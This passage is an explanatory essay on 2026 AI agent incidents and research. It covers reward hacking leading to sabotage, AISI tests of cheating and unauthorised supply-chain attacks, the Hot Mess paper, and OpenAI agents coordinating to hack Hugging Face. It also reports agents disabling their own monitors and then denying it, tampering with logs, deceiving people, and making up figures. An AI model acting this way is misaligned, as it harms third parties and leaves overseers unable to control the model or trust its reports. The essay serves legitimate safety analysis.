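Nobody had trained the model to sabotage anything. The researchers think the sabotage arose because the model had learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general. In support of this, they found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely stopped the other misbehavior, even though the model kept cheating. Ordinary safety training worked less well, leaving a model that behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some agent tasks.

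This result partly supports both sides. A small, familiar fault led abruptly to worse ones that the model's makers had not intended, which favors the alignment view. But researchers produced the problem in a laboratory, measured it and found an easy remedy, which favors the normal-technology view. The setup also made the problem more likely, since the model had read about the tricks beforehand and trained on tasks that rewarded them.

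Among released models, more capable ones do not always cheat more. In July 2026, AISI asked five models to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems under clear rules, and in some runs they cheated by using a shortcut or a forbidden action. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for Anthropic's models were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance alone could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models.

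### Attacks that nobody requested

Two months later, AISI found a much larger difference. It placed OpenAI models in a simulated security test, told them which systems they could attack, and recorded whether they attacked any others. In particular, it looked for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people's programs depend on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

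GPT-6 Astra carried out elaborate attacks, inventing identities to deceive software developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It was the only one of the three models to ask for permission. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

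A rise in completed attacks could come from greater willingness to attack or from greater skill. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed attacks in about 6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in about 29%. Skill alone could explain this gap if both models started an attack in 30% of runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol could finish only about one in five of its attacks and GPT-6 Astra nearly all of them. AISI also saw more attack activity of various kinds from GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that it tried more often. But skill affects that figure too, since a weak model may give up before it does anything noticeable.

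By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in the company's own tests the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

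| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took over the Zero Energy network, as AISI had asked | Never | Every completed run | Help Net Security |
| Completed a supply-chain attack that AISI had not authorised | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs | Help Net Security |
| Went beyond the authorised target in OpenAI's test | 48% | 0% | Socket |

These results can all be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. A model could learn to respect an obvious boundary almost perfectly and still cross a less obvious one when that helps it finish its task. If so, its overall rate of violations would fall while the remaining violations became more serious. This is only one possible reading, and confirming it would take many more tests.

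Tests of three models from one company can show that misbehaviour may increase a great deal from one model to the next under the same conditions. They can't establish a trend. They also can't show that greater capability caused the increase, because the models were trained differently. Pan and his co-authors avoided this problem by training small agents on the same reward and varying their capabilities. Nobody outside the AI companies can do the same with the largest models.

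AISI's tests have two other limitations. A model may have noticed that the environment was a simulation and behaved differently as a result, which AISI considers the main limitation. The tests also drew on earlier incidents. AISI found this information valuable for designing tests, but warned that a full assessment requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown, which it calls an urgent open question. Tests based on past incidents are better at finding failures of the same kind, so they provide little evidence that new kinds will not appear.

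### Consistent errors and scattered ones

In statistics, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy has bias, and one that gives a different wrong reading each time has variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this distinction in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how AI models fail. A model that pursued the wrong goal would make biased errors, because it would keep arriving at the same unwanted result, while a "hot mess" would do something different each time.

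They divide a model's average error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Their measure of incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0%, when every error is the same, to 100%, when the errors follow no consistent pattern.

Suppose an agent writes a program 30 times and passes a particular test 27 times. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, its average score is 0.9. The error is the average squared distance from a perfect score of 1, which is 3/30, or 0.10. The squared bias is the square of the distance between the average score and a perfect score, which is 0.1², or 0.01. The remaining 0.09 is variance, so incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is 90%.

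Incoherence measures how inconsistent an agent's errors are, so it can differ between two agents that both pass 80% of ten tests on average. If one agent always fails the same two tests, its incoherence is 0%. If the other has an 80% chance of passing each test, its incoherence is 80%. Rerunning a failed test will often fix the problem for the second agent but never for the first.

### What the Hot Mess experiments found

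The researchers used multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, and programming problems in which an agent had to repair real software. They also asked models questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off. The leading models they tested were Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. To study the effect of size, they mainly used Qwen3, a family of models with the same design in different sizes. They collected at least 30 answers to each question.

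Their clearest finding is that errors became more incoherent on every kind of task when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, setting the half with more reasoning against the half with less. Both halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer answers were much more scattered. In an extreme example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected.

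Size had no such consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become more scattered on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. In other words, they learned the correct target faster than they learned to reach it reliably. If the same were true of much larger systems, a powerful AI would be more likely to pursue the right goal unreliably than to pursue the wrong goal competently.

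The paper also reports a small survey in which one group of people ranked 60 organisms, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence. Another group ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent goal explained their behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. One commenter on LessWrong objected that a thermostat counts as more coherent than Google on this definition. The survey result may show only that intelligent agents have many complicated goals, not that they are bad at achieving them.

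Averaging several answers from o4-mini to the same question reduced the variance, or scatter, in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. The researchers point out that this is often impractical for agents acting in the world, because an action such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

### Industrial accidents and the objections

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. This would be close to the continuity view because the harm, though possibly enormous, would come from a familiar kind of mistake. They also think researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly chosen training goals.

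That last recommendation reflects a limit of the experiments. Bias can come from a model failing to adopt its training goal, or from a training goal that differs from what people wanted. The researchers believe their tasks contained little of the second kind, because exam questions and software tests have clear right answers, unlike people's wishes for a company or a country. They warn that bias from a poor training goal could come to dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the main danger in the alignment argument, that a system learns the wrong thing because its training rewarded the wrong thing.

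In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM disputed the conclusion, arguing that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments on size. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. The researchers replied that two of the three settings they had highlighted showed more incoherence in more intelligent systems, and that they had claimed overall only that size does not reliably remove it. They agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence and revised their blog post.

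RobertM's more important objection is that the share of errors that are scattered is a poor guide to danger. Suppose an agent handling a million payments makes 1,000 random mistakes and deliberately steals once, taking enough to ruin the company. Almost all of its errors are scattered, but the theft is the one that matters. The authors replied that a model with mostly scattered errors would still be safer, because it would not pursue the same wrong goal in every copy and at every moment. This is reasonable if the goal requires many copies or a long campaign, but less reassuring if one successful run would be enough.

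Another LessWrong commenter defended the connection with alignment. If capabilities generalise further than alignment, as Soares expects, a capable system in an unfamiliar situation would competently pursue the wrong objective, so its errors would be consistent. The commenter therefore took scattered errors as some evidence against Soares's premise, but as extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems. RobertM replied that a deceptive system could make friendly, scattered errors for as long as people were measuring it, so the measurements would look the same whether or not the system was deceptive.

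*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation of the finding about length. A short chain of reasoning may make only one answer to a question seem plausible, while a longer chain can support several. The scatter would then come from the questions and would show little about the models. The correlation between length and scatter would still hold, but its meaning would be less clear.

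Long runs do not always produce scattered results. On the Zero Energy network, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, far longer than an exam question takes, and every completed run reached the goal. Long reasoning may be mainly a sign that a task is near the limit of what a model can do. As that limit rises, models may succeed reliably at tasks where their failures are scattered today, including tasks people would rather they did not do.

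### Purposeful within a run, scattered between runs

AISI's test of unrequested attacks shows another weakness of the measure. GPT-6 Astra was supposed never to attack anything out of scope, but it completed an attack in 29.2% of runs. By the formula above, the error is 0.292, made up of a squared bias of about 0.085 (0.292²) and a variance of about 0.207. Incoherence is therefore about 71%, which would classify the behaviour as mostly scatter. Yet in a successful attack the model invented identities, deceived people and delivered malicious code, all to the same end.

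An agent can therefore be inconsistent from run to run and purposeful within a run. In a reply on LessWrong, the paper's authors acknowledged a related point, that they had measured only whether errors agree across separate attempts, not whether the errors within one attempt fit together. Coherence within an attempt may matter more for an agent that works alone for hours. A person who commits fraud on a third of working days is inconsistent from day to day, but would still worry most employers.

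Some failures are hard to put in either category because nobody knows how the model understood its instructions. When AISI asked models about their cheating in the July tests, the models often described the forbidden action as allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. A model that consistently misreads a rule will make biased errors without having any hidden aim, and clearer instructions might prevent them. But GPT-6 Astra still made occasional attacks after AISI had clarified the scope, which suggests that clearer instructions will not fix every case.

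*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the incoherence measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. *Strained Coherence* (2026) describes how a coding agent sometimes states that there is a problem with what it is doing and then continues without solving it, a kind of failure that would be easy to miss in an average.

In the paper's example, an agent has to work out a diagram of arrows that shows which quantities influence which others, and one rule says that no arrow may point at the quantity U. The agent notices that its diagram breaks this rule and reverses the offending arrows, so the diagram obeys the rule but the agent hasn't worked out what influences what. The agent had the information it needed and noticed the conflict, so the failure is neither a lack of ability nor an unnoticed bug. Another model then read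 records of agents' work and flagged such moments, to test whether the pattern could be detected automatically and used to predict failure. If this works well, it would support the normal-technology side's hope for monitoring, at least while agents state the conflict openly.

### Reliability has improved less than ability

The last experiment comes from the normal-technology side. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, with Narayanan among them, tested 15 models released over 24 months. They argue that average success rates hide much of what a user needs to know, such as whether an agent that succeeded yesterday will succeed today. They borrowed four requirements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measures:

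- **Consistency.** An agent should get similar results, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness.** It should still work when a tool times out, a database returns its columns in a different order, or a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". If an agent succeeds 60% of the time normally and 45% of the time with faulty tools, it scores 45/60, or 0.75.
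- **Predictability.** Its confidence should match its results, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims to be 80% sure.
- **Safety.** When it fails, it should do limited harm.

One of their measures, outcome consistency, looks like the opposite of incoherence but behaves differently. If an agent completes a task in a proportion *p* of its attempts, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On a single pass-or-fail test, its incoherence is the pass rate, *p*.

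| Pass rate on one test | Error | Incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.96 |

An agent that improves from 50% to 99% on a test becomes more "incoherent", a term that describes its remaining errors, and also more "consistent", which describes all its attempts. A finding that models become more incoherent as they grow more capable therefore does not show that they are becoming less dependable.

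Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over the two years, even though the models succeeded at more tasks. Models from different companies did about equally well, which suggests that the problem comes from the current technology rather than from one careless developer. The researchers say that consistency and predictability most need further research.

This is good evidence for part of the continuity view. If reliability keeps lagging, many future failures will be blunders by agents that usually do the job. But the table of 20-step tasks shows why small gains matter. An agent whose success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99% finishes more than twice as many 20-step tasks. Slow progress on reliability could therefore lead to a fairly sudden change in what people trust agents to do.

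Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for a related reason. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the violation. An agent that behaves perfectly 99% of the time and does something catastrophic 1% of the time would score 0.99 on safety, and averaging that with its other scores would hide the catastrophe. They treat any decline in safety as a separate warning.

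They also chose not to study deliberate attacks on agents or whether an agent has the right values. Their results help estimate how often agents will make mistakes, but provide little evidence about what a reliable agent would try to do. If an agent became reliable before its developers had given it the right goals, it would pursue the wrong goals more reliably.

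## The agent incidents of 2026 and how each side reads them

Researchers had to stage most of the misbehaviour described so far, but in 2026 AI companies began to report agents doing similar things to real organisations. These were loss-of-control incidents, in which an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators do not direct or promptly stop it. The largest, the July attack on Hugging Face, is also the best documented, because OpenAI published a technical report and let outside researchers read the agents' records.

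### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the computer-security skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that it did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program to attack and one specified weakness to use. The agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program's defences protect. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet and away from its other systems. It had also switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests in its public products, to measure the most the models could do.

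ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved using the specified weakness, which was a mistake in the test. An agent given an impossible task could either fail or look for another way to score.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on 8 July some of them discovered that they could leave messages in a service they all used for installing software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched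 never used the message board.

Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on every task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood. They held back from using it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so submitting the flags would have earned full marks. Instead, the agents spent days trying to make the cheat look legitimate.

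Some agents thought that private data on Hugging Face might show how the grader worked. On 10 July one found working login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Over the next three days agents used these logins, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to get into its live systems and download four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, agents had also gained administrator control over part of its research computing by 19 July. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and four days later it stopped all training and use of the research model.

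### What the agents were after

METR's evidence about motives comes mainly from the agents' written reasoning, the notes a model writes for itself as it works. METR studied 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 gave getting information about the grader, or access to it, as a reason, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR used an AI system to sort the reasons and had no time to check the sorting closely, but it is clear that many agents had no definite idea of how the attack would help and hoped to come across something useful.

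The agents knew that nobody had authorised them to attack Hugging Face. One noted that the user had given permission only for the test program. Another had the same concern but dismissed it, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

Ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating people to get past security, although the agents were working from a computer they had hacked. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

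Some agents also ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent that was running short of computing budget gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more budget left, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain this behaviour, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the question.

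At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. The clearest attempts to mislead people targeted Hugging Face. One agent, for example, described a malicious code change as a temporary diagnostic.

One weakness of these findings is that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the records, which were very long. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents in the records, and could not rule out that it had lied. METR also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is what the alignment side would most like to know.

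### Other incidents

OpenAI's agents had been using public websites as message boards since at least May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. OpenAI knew about the edits but kept them quiet because it considered the case similar to others it had already described. Reuters then reported that the agents had used ten more websites. The agents had not hacked these sites, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* compares the activity to spam.

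Some agents went further while doing ordinary research. In June, an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian government health portal and opened private files as well as public ones. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the Australian authorities said the agent had not seen anyone's personal data. Another agent used an exposed access key without permission while answering a question about earnings in a California county. It still could not find the figures, so it made some up and presented them as real, as Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports.

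OpenAI disclosed that case in September with five others, the first under a new reporting process. In October it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Its review of the records will take months.

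A few cases concern the safeguards themselves. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes two from October. In one, a person told an agent not to send messages on the company's chat system, and the agent treated this as permission to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. In the other, an agent copying code from another project removed its own monitor and then told the programmer that it had not. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

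On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI is not certain of the cause but thinks it may be safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* also describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all during tests that it had mistakenly connected to the internet:

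- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's system and read a user's personal information after it had tried and failed to abort.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems installed.

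AISI recorded 19 cases of models using social engineering in August, 17 involving Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers working with ROME, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported in December 2025 that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

Nobody knows how common such incidents are. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up about 8% from the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The rise came just after the Hugging Face attack had made people more likely to notice and report such events. California's attorney general claims that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Such totals also combine events of very different severity, since an unwanted edit to a wiki and a break-in at a company each count as one.

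### The alignment reading

Many people who work on AI safety see the incidents mainly as a failure of alignment. The agents understood the limits on their task and crossed them anyway, so clearer instructions alone would not have stopped them. In this reading, worse incidents will follow as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning.

OpenAI's own investigation supports part of this account. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. This illustrates the first premise of the argument for discontinuity, that training by results can teach a system something its developers did not intend.

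OpenAI had also trained the research model during weeks when agents had an accidental message board and access to the internet. The model may therefore have learned to expect both, although OpenAI does not claim this. If the model did learn this, the behaviour in July was less spontaneous than it appeared.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, regards the attack as one of several significant losses of control so far. He warns that similar events could easily occur in financial markets. His larger concern is a question for the companies: "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" One of METR's three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

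The evidence that the agents had a dangerous aim is much weaker than the evidence that they were willing to break rules. They wanted to pass a test. They wrote openly about cheating in reasoning that people could read, and seldom tried to hide from people, so this was not a treacherous turn. The October case, in which an agent gave a programmer false information about a monitor, is closer to one, but that agent may only have misreported its work, as the agent that made up earnings figures did.

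OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about large numbers of agents. If one agent in 20 would attack under test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10 attackers among 20,000 agents, and in July a single agent found the logins that the others used.

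The July records cannot show whether such behaviour grows with capability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI has not published how many of each it launched. If it had launched 19 times as many agents on the research model as on Sol, agents on the two models would have been equally likely to join. AISI's later comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra completed far more unauthorised attacks than two earlier models, is better evidence.

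### The security reading

Many computer-security specialists, and much of the technology industry outside AI, blame the companies. In their view, OpenAI gave powerful, persistent software a route to the outside world, monitored it too little and was careless about its access. Anthropic's four incidents fit this view well, because its test environments should have had no internet access.

Much in OpenAI's report supports the continuity view. Many of its research agents shared one set of login details for the service that became their message board. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concludes that familiar principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs, separating systems and checking identities properly, are as vital as ever.

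California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a version of this argument when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. He blames an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has tested the allegations.

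A lack of "basic precautions" does not explain everything that went wrong, however. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software-installation service. It took the service offline, removed the shared login, blocked the weak points it knew about and restarted its tests on 7 July. The agents got out the next day through a different flaw that nobody had known about. After the attack, OpenAI removed the service from that environment altogether. It could have done so earlier, but complete isolation has a drawback, because agents need to install software for many tasks.

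Poor security also does not explain why the agents tried to get out. Better security would have protected Hugging Face in July whatever the agents' goals were, but it would not have revealed to OpenAI that its training was rewarding agents for cheating.

OpenAI accepts both explanations. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the company attributed the incidents it disclosed in September to weak security controls and to models improving faster than it had expected.

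### Narayanan and Kapoor's revisions

Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position in their essay of 14 September in AI as Normal Technology. They agree with the security specialists that the incidents are primarily a security problem, but they don't think old methods are enough. They say AI control needs research into better methods, work to turn existing methods into usable tools, and changes within companies to make sure people use them. They think an extra dollar spent on control is likely to achieve more than one spent on alignment, because alignment has received by far the most attention and money.

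They also reject what they see as the AI safety community's assumption that an out-of-control agent is inherently catastrophic. They prefer to identify particular dangers and defend against each one. Computer attacks are the urgent case because agents can carry them out on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor also list biological risks and military AI, although their 2025 essay left out military AI.

One of the essay's three concessions is that its authors "did not pay sufficient attention to safety risks that arise during development and evaluation". Their premise about slow adoption leaves out these risks because it does not cover a company's own tests.

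Another concession is that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". This affects their premise that firms bear the cost of accidents, or that governments can make them do so. OpenAI's fame, expert staff and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment were not enough to ensure such precautions. The concession makes their view more pessimistic, but it is still a continuity view, since earlier industries also neglected safety until someone forced them to improve.

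The last is that they underplayed "jaggedness", the unevenness of AI's abilities, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as computer security. This is probably the most important of the three. Their argument about power depends on limits outside the AI system, but computers enforce many of these limits through passwords, permissions and sandboxes. A system that is mediocre at most things but excellent at breaking into computers can remove some of them itself.

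They say that many of their distinctive claims have held up, especially the continuity hypothesis. They point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. They add that the public reacted fiercely even though the harm was fairly small, and they credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure. They see whether companies now change their behaviour as a test of how useful their framework is.

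Early results of that test are mixed. OpenAI now lets any employee report a suspected incident, and it aims to disclose simple cases within six business days. It has invited four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo will see only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material on security or commercial grounds. In October, three months after the attack, OpenAI also said it had found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, so its safeguards still had fairly simple gaps.

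### What was old and what was new

Whether the Hugging Face attack was a new kind of failure depends on which of the six senses of continuity someone has in mind.

| Sense | What was familiar | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability gains | The models themselves did not change during the attack | Agents working together quickly did things that one agent probably could not |
| Mechanism | Reward hacking on a faulty test, exposed logins, weak isolation | Hundreds of agents organised the cheating among themselves |
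| Source of the harmful aim | OpenAI asked for success on a test | Agents gave up their own success for a group project that nobody had assigned |
| Scale and reversibility | Stolen code and logins, which the companies could contain | No new kind of damage |
| Small failures first | Agents had misused the same service since May | People missed what the earlier cases meant |
| Existing remedies | Stricter isolation would have prevented the attack | One repair lasted about a day |

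In the first row, the change came from the number of agents. On 8 July the agents were strangers working in parallel. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 of them had posted nearly 1,200 messages, and within days they had coordinators, assignments, vetoes and a way of proving who had sent a message. Testing one agent at a time would have missed all of this. METR is cautious about how much the cooperation helped, because the agents also got in one another's way and never achieved their main goal. But some of their experiments were impossible for an agent working alone. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so only another agent that is still running can learn what the grader does afterwards.

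Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented the attack, just as fixing a faulty reward prevents ordinary reward hacking. This makes its mechanism look like that of earlier failures. But many agents joined after reading messages from others, and some accepted assignments from agents they knew nothing about. Fixing the tasks would not protect an agent with a good task from a persuasive message. Developers would also have to train agents to distrust instructions from other agents, which few earlier failures required.

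The source of the aim is harder to classify. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to harm Hugging Face, and the agents were pursuing a version of the goal they had been given, as the boat that circled for points had done. The group project was different because agents whose computing budgets ran out passed on their work, so the project outlasted many of them. In July, then, agents with limited budgets worked towards results they would never see. They did not do this to preserve themselves, and training in teamwork may explain it, but it shows that agents with short tasks can work on longer projects. This weakens one objection to the alignment argument, that an agent with a short task has no reason to care what happens afterwards.

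The damage was well within the range that societies have recovered from before. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen logins, and OpenAI rebuilt the systems its agents had taken over. People cannot take back information that the agents have already read, but that is true of any theft of information. The agents did not resist when people shut them out. Some noticed that their logins had stopped working and reported it on the message board, and at least two decided to wait. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that standard, OpenAI failed to constrain its agents but could still stop them once it understood what was happening.

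### Were the agents ineffective before they were dangerous?

Narayanan and Kapoor's fifth premise is that an agent with a badly specified objective will be too ineffective to be dangerous. The July agents were both ineffective and dangerous, which shows a gap in this reasoning.

The agents were ineffective at what they were trying to do. In the period METR studied, they never found a general way to fool the grader. Some believed that Hugging Face might host the programs they were supposed to attack, but found no sign that it did. METR can't say whether the agents would eventually have succeeded, because many of the leading ones stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why.

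The agents were dangerous to Hugging Face because they were good at intermediate steps, such as getting into other people's computers, but bad at judging whether those steps were any use. They could therefore do a lot of damage without getting closer to their goal.

Failure may even have made the agents more dangerous. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those given impossible tasks. An agent that solved its task as intended had less reason to look for other methods. If persistent agents respond to failure by trying increasingly strange methods, their failures will not only produce poor results that lead a company to withdraw them.

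Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real business is a simpler case of the same problem. The run failed as a test of whether the agent could attack its fictional target, but the agent was effective enough that the business lost its records.

The premise is more plausible for agents that have to keep their jobs, but the July agents did their damage in a few days, during a test that OpenAI had designed to bring out their full ability.

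The agents' worst mistake was believing that the grader would check how they obtained their flags. Better-informed agents would have submitted the flags on the first night and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI might then have recorded high scores on impossible tasks and had less reason to look at how its agents got them.

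## Whether dangerous behaviour shows itself while it is still small

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more hopeful lesson from the July attack. In their September essay for AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the year's incidents support their continuity hypothesis, because the agents drew wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces".

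The hypothesis is that dangerous behaviour occurs in a weak form before a strong one, and that people notice the weak form. This is reassuring only if institutions then fix what went wrong. If each of these three things were true of 90% of dangerous behaviours, independently of the others, people would catch and fix about 73% of them while they were small (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

### Early signs

In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a report on misaligned agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it study their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from test environments, inventing results and trying to cover their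 tracks.

OpenAI's own systems also produced early signs. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database it could not reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload the file. According to OpenAI, other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. These notes grew into the message boards that agents used in the July attack. Two weeks after the first note, agents had reached the internet without permission. The behaviour grew over about two months from something almost trivial, as the hypothesis predicts. In a treacherous turn, an agent would instead have behaved well until it could do real damage.

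Researchers disagree about whether the July attack was small. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports. Narayanan and Kapoor judge the attack by the harm the agents did, which was limited, although Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. Cotra judges it by how many of the abilities needed for a takeover the agents had shown, which can be most of them even when the damage is minor.

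Lists of known incidents are also biased, because they include only behaviour that somebody noticed. An agent that misbehaved and hid it well would not be among METR's 44 cases. The list can show that some dangerous behaviour appears early, but not that most of it does.

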